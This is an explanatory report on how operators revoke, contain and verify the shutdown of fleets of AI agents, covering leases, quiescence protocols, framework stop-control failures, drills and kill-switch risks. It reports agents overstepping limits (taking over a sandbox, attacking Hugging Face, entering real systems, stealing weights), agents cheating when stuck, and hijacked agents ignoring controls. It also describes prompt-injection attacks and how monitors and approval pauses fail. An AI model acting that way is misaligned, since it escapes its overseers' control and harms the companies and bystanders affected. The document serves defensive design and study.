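The large difference between the lease and the action limit for the sales agent is mostly arithmetic. The agent could take 100 actions per tick, so a 60-tick lease allowed 6,000 actions, while the limit allowed 50. The agent would reach that limit in half a tick, so it would need 120 times as many renewals as with the lease. A half-tick lease would also have allowed 50 actions. The lease did badly with the abnormal agent because it lasted 3,000 ticks and the simulation only 300. With the payment agents, the action limit did slightly worse than the lease and much worse than pushed events.

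A limit on actions is most useful when an agent might suddenly speed up. Suppose a fraudster's instructions push the invoice agent from 5 calls a second to 500. If the issuer refuses renewals from the moment of revocation, a 10-second lease allows up to 5,000 stale actions, while a 50-action limit allows at most 50. But Parakhin's guarantee depends on the issuer refusing immediately. With the 10-second propagation delay from the earlier example, the agent could keep renewing until the revocation reached the issuer, and would take up to 500 × 10 + 50 = 5,050 actions. At its normal speed it would take up to 100, the same as with a 10-second TTL.

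Slow agents have the opposite problem. An agent that acts once an hour could keep a 50-use credential for two days. The company can avoid both problems by making each credential expire after 50 actions or 10 seconds, whichever comes first.

If the bank and the accounts database each keep their own count, the agent gets 50 actions at each. A gateway in front of both can keep a single count that the agent can't reset. Parakhin acknowledges that a hostile agent could still choose its 50 most harmful actions, and one large payment may do more damage than the other 49 actions together. The company should therefore also limit how much money the agent can pay out. Revoking the agent's access also doesn't remove the information it has already read.

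### When the controller can't reach part of the fleet

A network partition is a break that leaves two parts of a system running but unable to communicate. Suppose 600 of the company's 2,000 agents run on one cloud service, together with the databases they use, and the company loses its connection to that service at 2:00. At 2:05 an operator revokes all 2,000 agents, but the order reaches only the 1,400 outside that service.

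The other 600 agents receive no message, just as they would if the operator had not revoked them, so they must act the same way in both cases. If they stop after five minutes without contact, they will also stop during any longer outage when nothing has been revoked. Agents that keep working through outages will also keep working after a revocation until the outage ends. Better software can't remove this tradeoff, so the operator has to choose between keeping the agents available during outages and guaranteeing that they stop within a fixed time.

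If the 600 agents fail open and the connection returns at 2:30, they can take 600 × 5 × 1,500 = 4.5 million actions after the revocation. If they fail closed with a TTL of 300 seconds, their credentials all expire by 2:05, so there are no agents left for the revocation to stop. But they would also have stopped by then without a revocation, and the company would have lost 25 minutes of their work.

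Putting a second renewal server inside that cloud service would keep the agents running, but that server would also lose contact with the company, so the operator would have to decide how long it may keep renewing. A second network connection makes partitions rarer. If the company can still reach the bank, the bank can refuse the agents' payments even if no one can reach the agents.

In *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, Zhu and Wang (2026) choose the guaranteed stop for a related problem. Their system refuses or quarantines an agent's actions until it has current, authenticated evidence of permission. This also covers an agent that was offline during a revocation and later presents an old, saved permission. When the connection returns at 2:30, the company's services should likewise check for revocations before accepting anything from the 600 agents, including queued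 requests.

How long an agent should be allowed to run without contact depends on its job. A chatbot that answers questions about opening hours can reasonably keep going for an hour or more, because with outdated permissions it can do little beyond giving a wrong answer. If it can also issue refunds, that permission should expire much sooner.

A payment agent should usually fail closed within seconds or minutes, because most payments can wait and a fraudulent one may be impossible to recover. The agent could keep reading invoices and preparing payments during the outage, as long as it sends no payments until it has renewed its permission. On payday, the company may prefer to have a person release the payments.

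A drone that loses radio contact would fall if it just stopped, so its lease has to end in an action, such as flying home or landing. The lease also has to tolerate short gaps in contact. *Scalable Attestation Resilient to Physical Attacks for Embedded Devices in Mesh Networks* (2017) describes a network in which a device that misses one heartbeat can't obtain any later ones. That makes sense for a sensor that may have gone silent because somebody was tampering with it, but under the same rule a drone that passed behind a hill would lose its permission for the rest of the flight.

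The operator can give the drone's permissions different lifetimes. Permission to start another delivery might end after 30 seconds without contact, and permission to fly home might last as long as the battery. Someone with a radio jammer could still force the drone to turn back. If the operator revokes a permission while the drone is out of contact, the drone will follow the rules it took off with, and the operator may not know where it is until it lands or the signal returns.

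## How can an operator tell that everything has stopped?

An operator's dashboard may show no running process and no valid credential while the agent's earlier work is still taking effect elsewhere. In Zhu and Wang's counterexample, a queued message completes a transaction after the controller has cancelled the task, revoked the token and seen the process exit. All three signals are accurate, but an operator might wrongly take them as proof that everything has stopped.

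| Signal | What it proves | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Successful reply to a cancellation request | One endpoint accepted or attempted the cancellation | The work itself, its sub-agents and any prepared payments may carry on |
| Revoked token | The issuer no longer accepts that token | Credentials derived from it may still work, and services may finish jobs they accepted earlier |
| Exited process | That one process ended | Scheduled jobs, queued messages and credentials survive on other machines |

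The operator wants evidence of quiescence, which in Zhu and Wang's sense means that none of the services covered can accept any further action under a revoked permission, and that the records account for any unfinished work those services accepted earlier. That work may still take effect, and the agents don't all have to be idle. For example, a paperwork agent could work on payroll's documents all afternoon without using any of the invoice agent's revoked permission.

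### A protocol for proving a stop

Zhu and Wang's protocol deals with one root permission at a time, meaning the original grant from which an agent's other permissions derive. Suppose the company's permission to pay suppliers is at version 7 when the operator decides to stop the invoice agent:

1. The operator retires the root permission. A central ledger marks version 7 as retired and moves on to version 8. In the same step it fixes the list of services to check and the list of messages already sent under version 7.
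2. The issuer blocks new grants. It refuses to create, pass on, reactivate or widen any permission that rests on version 7. Work that already has permission can still get through.
3. Each service that can produce an effect puts up a fence. The bank, for example, starts rejecting version 7 and checks the version as it commits each payment. It also signs a receipt for every unfinished version 7 payment that it accepted before the fence went up.
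4. The services account for messages in transit. Each message has its own identity number. For every message sent, there must be exactly one record that the receiver accepted it, that a fence rejected it or that it expired.
5. A verifier returns one of three verdicts. "Quiescent" means that every service has reported and all the records match. "Not quiescent" means that the verifier has found something still live, such as an open job. "Indeterminate" means that evidence is missing or contradictory.

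The fourth step is necessary because two services can both correctly report that they are idle while a message is travelling between them. Counting messages wouldn't be enough, since one lost message and one duplicate would leave the totals equal.

If a service doesn't respond, the check on whether the agent has stopped remains inconclusive, however long the operator waits. Many monitoring tools would instead show the agent as stopped after a timeout.

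In the earlier example, the verifier could return "quiescent" and the fraudulent payment would still leave the bank at 2:10. The bank doesn't check permission again before releasing the payment, so the protocol treats it as already committed, and the bank would sign a receipt for it. The receipt would at least tell the operator which payment to phone the bank about. If the bank checked permission again at release, it could put the fence there and block the payment.

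Zhu and Wang tested the protocol in 17 cases, using a ledger in a local file, a separate worker process and simulated effects. In the main comparison, the worker had already scheduled an action before anyone intervened. The action took effect in both cases with cancellation alone, and also when the controller retired the root permission without a fence. When the controller also added a fence, the service rejected the action in both cases. Two further cases, one with a restart and one with a process that held outdated information, ended the same way.

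All 17 outcomes matched the ones Zhu and Wang had registered. A separately written checker confirmed every result. It also rejected all 44 records that Zhu and Wang had altered, even though they had recalculated the digital fingerprints that would normally expose a change. The comparison is good evidence that the fence itself stops late actions, because the scheduled work was the same each time. But Zhu and Wang chose the cases, and the tests used no real bank, queue or cloud service.

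To support a quiescent verdict, a service has to list its unfinished work, enforce a fence and confirm what happened to each item. The main obstacle is that few outside services are likely to do all this today. Without it, the operator can't tell whether a late payment is still waiting, and the verdict has to be indeterminate. Waiting for the agent's credentials to expire takes at most the TTL plus the propagation delay, but it doesn't cancel work the service has already accepted.

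### Stop controls in agent frameworks

Many companies build their agents with a framework, which is ready-made software that includes controls for pausing and cancelling a run. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026), cited by Zhu and Wang, studies these controls in six open-source frameworks. The main tests used small scripted programs instead of AI models, so a failure could come only from the framework. The table shows whether an action took effect when the control should have prevented it.

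| Framework | During a pause for approval | After a cancellation | After a timeout | Twice, when a run resumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| CrewAI | Has no such pause | Yes | Reported the timeout only after the action | No result |
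| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The approval failure happens when an agent takes two actions in the same step. Suppose the invoice agent proposes changing the supplier's bank details and, in the same step, making a payment that needs approval. The framework holds the payment but changes the bank details while the approver is still reading the request, so a rejection comes too late to prevent that change.

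Khan also ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows in LangGraph. All 577 actions in the same step as the pause went ahead, and none of the 694 actions that were in later steps or depended on the approval did. The fault is therefore predictable, and a developer can avoid it by putting an action that needs approval in a step of its own.

Most of the cancellation failures involved tools running on a separate thread, a part of the program the framework couldn't interrupt. In three of the frameworks, including OpenAI's, the same tool stopped properly when Khan wrote it in a form the framework could interrupt. An operator who sees a "cancelled" message usually can't tell which kind of tool the agent was using.

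When AI models ran the unmodified frameworks, an action still went ahead during an approval pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. The fault didn't appear in more natural tasks from an existing benchmark, because models made their changes one at a time. But malicious text in what an agent read could reliably trigger it. An operator is most likely to need the controls when an attacker is steering the agent, so the result from ordinary tasks offers little reassurance.

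Khan's remedy is to route every action through SoundGate, a program outside the framework. It holds actions during a pause and refuses any that arrive after a cancellation. SoundGate blocked all the failures in the table, added about a millisecond to each change, and handled roughly 12,000 actions a second on one machine. That would just cover the 10,000 calls a second from the company's 2,000 agents. But SoundGate works only if the agents have no other route to the services, the condition Anderson set for a reference monitor in 1972.

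Switching frameworks may not help much. Khan ran the same tests on Temporal, software that keeps long jobs going through crashes. Temporal prevented repeated actions, but actions could still take effect during a pause or after a timeout. To find out whether an action happened, operators should check the records of the bank or database rather than rely on the framework's own records.

### Revoking one link with VERA

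Shutting down every agent below the invoice agent would make a stop simpler to prove, but some of those agents may also be working for somebody else. VERA, the system from Liu and colleagues, works out which agents should lose their permission when an operator withdraws a single delegation.

Suppose the company authorises an invoice agent and a payroll agent. Both delegate work to a paperwork agent, which delegates some of it to a translation agent. The operator now revokes the link from the invoice agent to the paperwork agent. VERA lists every agent that a chain of valid delegations connects to the company, removes the revoked link and makes the list again. Any agent that has dropped off the list loses its permission. If G is the full set of links and e is the revoked one, the agents to cut off are:

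reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e})

Here "reach" means the agents on the list, and the backslash means "without". All four agents are on the list before the revocation and remain on it afterwards, because the paperwork and translation agents are still connected through payroll. No agent loses permission, though the paperwork agent can no longer rely on the invoice agent's. A system that cuts off everything below the revoked link would have stopped the paperwork and translation agents and interrupted payroll.

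If the operator also revokes the link from payroll, the paperwork and translation agents both drop off the list. Software can easily get this wrong by handling the two revocations separately. If it starts from the full set of links each time and removes only one, the other link remains and both agents keep their permission. The software has to remove both links before it makes the new list.

An operator can also revoke too little by searching only the company's own records. If payroll had never used the paperwork agent and another firm ran the translation agent, revoking the invoice agent's link should cut off both agents, but that search would miss the translation agent.

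Liu and colleagues tested VERA on 500 recorded runs of LangGraph workflows, 20 runs of each of 25 combinations of workflow and input. It identified the right agents in every run. In 320 cases it preserved a shared agent that the cruder method would have cut off. The repeats make the sample less varied than 500 different combinations would be, and the results don't show how often companies share agents in this way.

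The rule also assumes that any one valid delegation is enough. If the paperwork agent needed permission from both departments, losing either should stop it. VERA determines only which agents may continue, so it doesn't trace messages that agents have already sent.

A shared agent might also finish the invoice agent's work and record it as payroll's. Zhu and Wang's protocol lets an unfinished job continue only if it formally moves to another current permission that covers exactly that job without relying on the revoked one. Payroll's permission to collect tax forms wouldn't cover a request for a supplier's bank details, so that request would have to stop.

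### Restricting an agent before revoking its permission

An operator may want to limit an agent before there is enough evidence to revoke its permission. *Agent-ZTA* (Khan and Syed, 2026) distinguishes the most an agent may do under its delegation, which is set by its credential, from what it may do at a given moment. If a warning arrives about any agent in the chain, a policy outside the model can reduce what the agent may do, even though all the credentials are still valid.

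Suppose a monitor reports at 2:03 that the invoice agent may have read a fraudulent email. The policy could refuse requests that the paperwork agent makes on the invoice agent's behalf, or run them in a "jail", a sandbox with fewer permissions. Requests made on payroll's behalf would continue as usual. If the translation agent opens a malicious document, the policy can also restrict the agents further up the chain that gave it the work. By default, the policy refuses any request whose security information is missing or out of date.

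At five calls a second, restricting the invoice agent at 2:03 instead of revoking it at 2:05 could prevent up to 600 actions that the operator would otherwise have to trace. The restriction wouldn't affect the payment order that the bank accepted at 2:00. Khan and Syed work through examples on paper and report no experiments. Their design also depends on another system to detect the problem and send an accurate warning.

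### Agents that copy, replace or restore themselves

Some agents can modify their own code, run several versions of themselves or go back to an earlier one. An operator's list of agents could therefore be out of date within minutes. In their October 2026 paper on self-modifying agents, Zhu and Wang give the example of an agent with a spending limit of 100 units that makes two copies of itself. If each copy inherits the full limit, the two can spend 200 units between them without either exceeding its own limit.

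Their system keeps one account for the whole family of agents:

- Copies share whatever remains. If the original has spent 30 of its 100 units, its copies can have at most 70 between them.
- When a new version replaces an old one, a single entry in the ledger activates the new version and cuts off the old one. If these were separate steps, a crash between them could leave both versions working.
- An agent restored from an earlier version gets a new identity, even if every file is the same. It doesn't get back money it has spent or permission it has lost.
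- Revoking one version also revokes every version descended from it.

An operator doesn't have to find every descendant before the stop takes effect, because the bank will refuse any payment they attempt. But a copy may still be running, and it could cause harm through any service that doesn't make the same check.

In tests, the system made the expected decision in all 32 cases, each run in two ways. Zhu and Wang got the same 32 decisions with code from two public self-modifying systems, OurArk and the Darwin Gödel Machine. These are again small tests that the designers chose. The prototype doesn't verify who sends a request, so a real deployment would need to add that check before relying on the system against an agent that steals credentials.

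### Stand-down drills

Companies can find some of these failures before an emergency. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recommends that buyers run a stand-down drill before giving agents access to any system. The buyer tells the agents to stop, then checks that they can no longer reach its systems and are no longer doing anything. The buyer has to test the agents together, because separate tests would miss group behaviour, such as OpenAI's agents sharing a message board in July.

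Tsipursky describes a more detailed test in *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, an opinion piece about telecoms networks. An authorised employee gives a test agent several harmless changes to make, including an account update that waits in a queue and a notice to a supplier that hasn't gone out yet. Halfway through, the company withdraws permission. Tsipursky wouldn't accept a green light on a dashboard as proof that everything has stopped, so someone then independently checks the queue, the credentials, the delegated tasks and the logs.

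The company with 2,000 agents could make the drill harder by adding faults that staff might overlook. One test action should be scheduled for the next day, since a check five minutes after the stop would miss it. Another should come from an agent that isn't on the register. The company could also disconnect one service during the drill, so that the correct verdict is "indeterminate". If the team reports success anyway, it has been treating a lack of data as proof that everything stopped.

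The drill also needs a deadline. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion piece on defence, argues that people must be able to stop a system within the time its mission requires. An operator who discovers the fraud at 2:05 has five minutes. On July 28, AISI isolated the affected machines within an hour of detecting its agent's unusual data transfers, which was quick by most standards but would have been much too slow to stop the invoice payment.

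A drill in which nothing gets through also doesn't show that the failure rate is zero. If the company plants 100 independent test actions and none gets through, it can be 95% confident that the true failure rate for actions of that kind is below about 3%, because 0.97^100 is roughly 0.05. At a 3% failure rate, about 300 of 10,000 unfinished actions across the fleet would still get through. The drill provides no evidence about routes that nobody thought to include.

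### How many companies can revoke access quickly?

Only 6% of organisations can revoke a rogue agent's access within an hour, according to a survey of 900 senior technology leaders in the United States and the United Kingdom reported in Gravitee's *Enterprises Have Learned to Deploy AI Agents* (2026). An invoice agent could make 18,000 calls in that time. In the survey, 58% said they had already had to revoke an agent's access during a live incident, and only one in eight could fully reconstruct what an agent had done 30 days earlier.

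Gravitee sells software for managing agents, so a low figure helps its business. Other security vendors report higher figures. In Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026), 26% of companies could revoke a rogue agent's access within minutes. In Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research* (2026), 32% could automatically detect and contain an out-of-scope action within minutes, and another 55% needed hours and manual work.

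Anyone who can revoke access within minutes can also do it within an hour, so Gravitee's 6% and Okta's 26% can't both measure the same ability in similar companies. Some respondents may have been thinking of one login service and others of every place where an agent has access. All three surveys also rely on what people believe their companies can do, and a drill might prove them wrong. The 6% is therefore a poor estimate, but in each survey most respondents did not claim they could cut off an agent within minutes.

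Cequence Security also found that companies had paused or abandoned 31% of their agent pilots, many of which still had working credentials. A company making a register of its agents should probably start with those pilots, because nobody is likely to be watching them.

### Copies outside the operator's control

A company can make the services it uses refuse a revoked agent, wherever the agent is running, but that doesn't stop a copy of the model on somebody else's computer from working for another person or attacking another target. The copy might come from published weights, or an agent might have stolen the weights and moved them to a rented server. To stop the copy, somebody has to find the computer it runs on and switch it off or cut its connections.

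In a 2025 paper on halting dangerous AI activities, Barnett and colleagues treat confirming that everything has stopped as a problem for governments. Their proposals include tracking AI chips, concentrating them in registered data centres and inspecting those sites. These measures would work best if they were in place before an emergency, because reconstructing years of chip sales while an agent was spreading would take too long.

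A large data centre is hard to hide because it needs a huge power supply. But a server with eight GPUs, which can be enough to run a large model, uses only around 10 kilowatts, which an ordinary office building can supply. If a copy of the model is on a rented server, the cloud provider can look for it through customer accounts. If the server is privately owned, investigators may have only sales records and network traffic to help them find it.

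Network traffic can also point to the wrong owner. In July, OpenAI's agents took over a customer's sandbox at Modal, so someone tracing an attack back to that sandbox might have found Modal's customer before finding OpenAI. Hugging Face didn't learn whose agents had attacked it until a week after it cut them off.

In a RAND exercise, participants played senior US national security officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. According to RAND's *Infinite Potential*, they needed to know who was behind the attack before they could shape an international response. One practical reason is that the machines may be in a country where US authorities can't switch them off, so officials need to know which government or company to ask.

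Even a thorough search may miss a copy that is switched off or not connected to anything. If investigators shut down every machine they find and the attacks end, another copy could still be on a disk. By Zhu and Wang's standard, the verdict would remain indeterminate, and the operator should keep the revoked credentials blocked in case that copy starts up again.

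## What harm can a shutdown do, and can the switch be misused?

An operator who can stop 2,000 agents within seconds can also stop them by mistake or halfway through an important task. The harm depends on the safe state, the condition in which a stopped system does the least harm. An agent that drafts emails can stop safely at almost any point. Others can stop safely only at certain moments, or only if someone else takes over their work.

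### A half-finished database migration

Suppose an agent is converting a company's million prices from pounds to pence, in 1,000 batches of 1,000, and the operator ends its process after batch 600. The database now has 600,000 prices in pence and 400,000 in pounds, so any program that reads them will misread some by a factor of 100. If staff run the whole conversion again, a £40 item already converted to 4,000 pence will become 400,000 pence.

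Most databases can prevent part of this by treating each batch as a transaction, a group of changes that the database makes either completely or not at all. If the agent's connection drops during batch 601, the database undoes that batch. If the agent records its progress in the same transaction, staff know where to resume. And if the company's website uses the old price list until the last batch is done, customers never see a mixture of old and new prices. With these measures, the operator can cut the agent off at any moment.

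An operator who isn't sure the agent works this way could give it ten seconds to finish its current batch. But at five tool calls a second, a hostile agent could take 50 more actions in that time, so a grace period makes sense only when the operator still trusts the agent.

### Vehicles stopped in traffic

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and put out many of the city's traffic lights. Driverless taxis run by Waymo stalled at junctions. Waymo later said that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send staff a request to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars passed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, but requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service, had the cars pull over, and brought them back to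 their depots in groups.

The cars were behaving like fail-closed agents, which stop when they can't get approval, although nobody had used a kill switch. Waymo had introduced the confirmation step when its fleet was smaller. One car waiting for an answer does little harm, but a power cut can make many cars wait at the same time. A company that requires human approval for its agents' unusual actions could have the same problem if something unusual happens to all of them at once.

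Pulling over isn't always safer than stopping on the spot. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi hit a pedestrian in San Francisco after another car knocked her into its path. The robotaxi stopped, then tried to pull over while she was still underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet.

The right way to stop a self-driving car depends on the situation. An operator would usually do better to forbid new trips and let the car's driving software find somewhere to stop. If that software has failed, a separate, simpler system has to brake the car, even if it blocks a junction, because that may be less harmful than letting it keep driving.

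### Hospitals and power grids

Some agents have no safe state of their own. If a hospital uses an agent to sort test results and alert doctors to the urgent ones, stopping it corrupts no data, but a patient with a dangerous result may wait hours before anybody notices. The hospital can stop the agent safely only if it has enough staff with recent practice to read the results themselves.

A grid operator might use an agent to schedule power stations and batteries. If the agent were shut down, the grid could run for a while on its last schedule, because simpler automatic controls at the power stations correct small imbalances second by second. The schedule would become less accurate as demand changed, so staff would probably have more time to take over in the middle of the night than just before the evening peak.

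The financial technology publication A-Team Insight points out that services like these can also lose a well-behaved agent when somebody shuts down a data centre to stop another workload. The fallback therefore shouldn't depend on the same data centre or model as the agent. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security told ITPro that smaller companies face more risk because they are likely to depend on the same frontier models. When Anthropic withdrew two models in June, a hospital whose agent ran on one of them would have needed another supplier's model or enough staff to do the work.

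### The CrowdStrike outage

A control that reaches every machine can also break them all. On July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike sent its Falcon sensor a faulty file of detection rules. The rules made the sensor look for a 21st input value when it had only 20, so it read past the end of the list and crashed Windows. Microsoft estimated that this disabled 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights.

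CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many machines that had already received it crashed each time they started, before they could download a correction. Technicians had to delete the file from many of them by hand. It took about ten days for 99% of the sensors to come back online.

CrowdStrike's AI Kill Switch now uses the same sensor. An order to stop an agent differs from a file of detection rules, but both go from one source to a whole fleet, and both rely on software on the machine to read them correctly. A badly written rule sent to 2,000 agents' gateways could cut them all off at once, even without an attacker.

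After the outage, CrowdStrike began releasing such files in stages. A company could send each new gateway rule to 20 agents, then 200, then all 2,000, and pause after each stage to check that healthy agents still work. An emergency leaves no time for stages, so the company should install and test in advance the rule that refuses everything, then send only a short signed order to activate it. It also needs a way to repair a gateway that no longer starts.

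### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, lost over $460 million on August 1, 2012 because its trading did not stop when it should have. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the SEC, the US stock market regulator, describes what happened. Knight had installed new trading software on its servers, but a technician had missed one of the eight. Orders reaching that server activated old code that no longer kept track of how many shares it had already traded, so it kept trading. In about 45 minutes, 212 small customer orders led to 4 million trades.

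Knight's staff looked for the fault while the system was still trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly. New orders then activated the old code on those servers too. Going back to an earlier version is a normal response to a bad update, but here the earlier version contained the fault. Disconnecting the servers from the market would have stopped the faulty orders even if no one knew which version was causing them. The SEC found that Knight had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect.

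Disconnecting would not have undone the trades already made. When the orders stopped, Knight owned about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold about $3.15 billion of others that it would have to buy back. A trading firm that stops its agents still needs people who can manage what the agents have bought and sold.

Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but these weren't designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. The account where the trades accumulated had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced it, and the monitoring screen didn't display it. The SEC suggests that comparing the orders leaving the system with those entering it could have helped. Since 212 orders came in and millions went out, an automatic stop based on that comparison would have had little chance of being a false alarm.

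### How many healthy agents would a detector stop?

Few signs of trouble are that clear. Many products look for behaviour that differs from an agent's usual pattern, and they check so many events that even rare errors add up. According to SC Media's *Sweet Security introduces AI agent blocking to stop unauthorized actions in real-time* (2026), one such product analyses over a billion events a day. If it wrongly flagged one event in a million, it would raise over 1,000 false alarms a day.

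The company with 2,000 agents can estimate its own false alarms. Suppose that:

- a detector checks every agent once an hour, which makes 48,000 checks a day
- two of those checks involve an agent that really is misbehaving
- the detector flags 90% of misbehaving agents, and wrongly flags 1% of healthy ones at each check
- every alert stops the agent until someone has spent ten minutes reviewing it.

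The detector then makes about 480 mistaken stops a day (1% of 47,998) and 1.8 correct ones. If the errors are independent, the mistaken stops affect about 430 different agents, more than a fifth of the fleet. The table compares this detector with two alternatives.

| Detector | Misbehaving agents flagged | Healthy agents flagged, per check | Correct stops a day | Mistaken stops a day | Chance that an alert is right |
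|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 90% | 1% | 1.8 | 480 | 0.4% |
| Less sensitive | 50% | 0.1% | 1.0 | 48 | 2% |
| Two sensitive detectors that must agree | 81% | 0.01% | 1.6 | 4.8 | 25% |

The 50% in the second row is the share of malicious behaviour that Anthropic's monitoring caught in the company's own tests, according to Axios. The third row assumes that the two detectors make mistakes independently. If a busy month-end triggers false alarms in both, the number of mistaken stops could be many times higher.

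With the sensitive detector, the agents lose only 80 of their 48,000 hours of work a day. Reviewing the alerts also takes 80 hours a day, which would require three or four people on duty around the clock. With a 30-minute deadline like OpenAI's, responders would have to clear ten alerts every half hour. People who have dismissed hundreds of false alarms are more likely to dismiss a real one.

### Attacks through the switch

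If some of the company's agents watch for intruders, an attacker might first shut them down with a forged stop order. Requiring signatures from a quorum of key holders makes forgery harder, but it can't detect when key holders have signed an order because somebody threatened them or their families.

Limiting what each order can stop reduces the damage in both cases. If the company divides its agents into ten groups of 200, each with its own key holders, an attacker who coerces one set of holders can stop only a tenth of the fleet. But stopping the whole fleet in a real emergency then takes ten orders. Agents that watch for intruders should be in a group of their own, and the company should have people ready to take over from them.

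If a kill switch triggers automatically, an attacker may not need a key to set it off. *ReasAlign* (2026) explains that some detectors halt the agent's task whenever they find a prompt injection, which loses a lot of useful work. A fraudster could therefore email the company 2,000 invoices containing an obvious injection. The detector would correctly recognise each injection and halt every agent that opened an invoice.

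The company can avoid this by discarding the invoice, letting the agent continue, and stopping an agent only for its own actions. It could also limit automatic stops to 100 an hour, but an attacker might then set off 100 false alarms before starting the real attack. Agents flagged after the limit is reached should lose a dangerous permission, such as sending payments, until a person has reviewed them.

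### When a government uses the switch

A government could disable another country's systems through a supplier it controls. The order that led Anthropic to withdraw its two models in June targeted foreign nationals. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the United States has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal framework for when to use it. A hostile government without such a supplier could try to steal the revocation key or insert a malicious rule into an update.

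Chips that need a foreign authority's licence would increase this risk. A country can reduce it by running a model for essential services on its own computers and keeping the keys with the organisations that use the agents. But these precautions would make it harder for the supplier or its government to stop a dangerous agent abroad.

The most extreme way to shut down AI would itself be an attack. RAND's Michael Vermeer has assessed whether the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion high above the ground could stop a rogue AI by damaging electronics. He considers its effect highly uncertain because computers vary in how well they are shielded. The pulse also could not be confined to the machines running the AI, and he warns of damage to critical infrastructure and of nuclear escalation.

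### The case for milder responses

The security company Check Point thinks a kill switch should be a last resort. According to ETN, a Finnish electronics news site, Check Point says an agent hijacked by an attacker has to be stopped immediately and automatically, because people can't react fast enough. Much more often, Check Point says, an agent causes trouble by pursuing its task too determinedly. When it meets an obstacle, it uses a tool it shouldn't, deletes files or takes data from a source it has no permission to use.

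For the second kind, Check Point recommends steering, in which software compares each planned action with the agent's original task, blocks dangerous actions and offers a safe alternative. In Check Point's experiments, steering prevented attacks about as well as blocking alone, and agents finished their tasks nearly as often as with no protection. ETN gives no figures and notes that this was a research experiment, not a test of a commercial product. Check Point also warns that users will look for ways around security controls that interrupt work too readily.

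*Environment Steering* (Summers, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026) explains in more detail how steering can work. The system uses database tables to record what the agent and its harness are doing, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks how the data moves against written policies. For the invoice agent, a policy might forbid sending money to an account number that came from an email. If a fraudster emailed new bank details, the system would refuse the payment and tell the agent to use the number in the supplier's record or ask a clerk. The agent could then finish paying the other invoices.

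No attack in AgentDyn, a benchmark that includes attacks on agents, succeeded against Summers and colleagues' system. Agents also completed more of their tasks with the system than with no defence, perhaps partly because successful attacks distract unprotected agents from their work. But blocking every attack in a fixed set isn't strong evidence of security by itself. Asokan (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, notes that other defences with almost perfect scores have collapsed once attackers could adapt to them. The system's policies are outside the model, so an attacker can't override them by manipulating the model, but might find a route that no policy covers.

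Airlock Digital, which sells a product for steering agents, claims that blocking an agent without explanation can make it take bigger risks. Help Net Security's *Airlock Digital blocks unauthorized AI agent actions at the endpoint* (2026) gives no test results to support the claim, but in July OpenAI's agents did look for ways to cheat when they got stuck.

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, supports milder responses for a different reason. An operator can act narrowly or broadly at every level, for example by blocking one network address or many, or by disconnecting one chip or a whole data centre, and broader actions tend to disrupt more bystanders. The paper recommends asking where the incident is coming from, what the least disruptive action that would halt it is, who controls that action, and how anyone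 will check that it worked.

An executive at the software company ThoughtSpot similarly argues in TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents* that shutting down everything to stop one agent may do more damage than the agent would. That is a good argument against a single switch for the whole company, but not against being able to stop one agent completely.

### Agents that no longer obey their controls

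Steering works only while the agent is still subject to its controls. A hijacked model can ignore the suggested alternative, and the block on the original action fails if the agent has taken over the machine that enforces it.

Even an agent that would obey a correction may cause harm before it receives one. Ariel Assaraf, who runs the software monitoring company Coralogix, gives an example in Help Net Security's *Stop watching what AI agents say and start watching what they do* (2026). In a cybersecurity test, a configuration error gave an agent using Google's Gemini access to the internet, and it entered three real systems before it recognised the mistake and stopped. Assaraf argues that network isolation and an independent check before each action should have kept it out.

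Steering may also help a hostile agent. Airlock Digital says its explanations let agents learn the limits of the company's policy. A hostile agent can use this knowledge to find gaps in the policy, even though it helps honest agents comply. The company should therefore count refusals as well as explain them. If the invoice agent tries to pay the same unfamiliar account through the bank, then from the command line, then by emailing a clerk, the gateway could quarantine the agent after the third attempt.

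Feldgoise and colleagues accept that a broader and more disruptive stop may be justified when an agent has escaped without its operator knowing. Their first question, where the incident is coming from, may take days to answer. Until then, responders can't tell which narrow action would be enough, and may have to cut off a whole group of agents and reconnect each one once they have cleared it.

When responders do know which agent an alert concerns, they can compare the harm from a mistaken stop with the harm from waiting. Suppose stopping a healthy payment agent costs £200 in delayed work, and leaving a misbehaving one running during a review costs £10,000. Stopping is then cheaper on average if the alert has more than about a 2% chance of being right (200 ÷ 10,200). An alert from the sensitive detector alone has only a 0.4% chance of being right, so responders should just hold the agent's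 next payment for review. When two independent detectors agree, the chance is 25%, which is easily enough to justify stopping the agent. For an agent that dispatches ambulances, a mistaken stop might do as much harm as a missed one, in which case the threshold would be 50%. If an alert about that agent had a 25% chance of being right, the company should keep the agent running and have a human dispatcher approve each of its decisions.

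## Who can order a shutdown under the law?

A company doesn't need a law to shut down its own agents. The law matters when the company can't stop them, doesn't want to, or disagrees with a government about whether it should. The law then has to specify who must be able to stop a system, who may order a shutdown, and who checks that the shutdown works.

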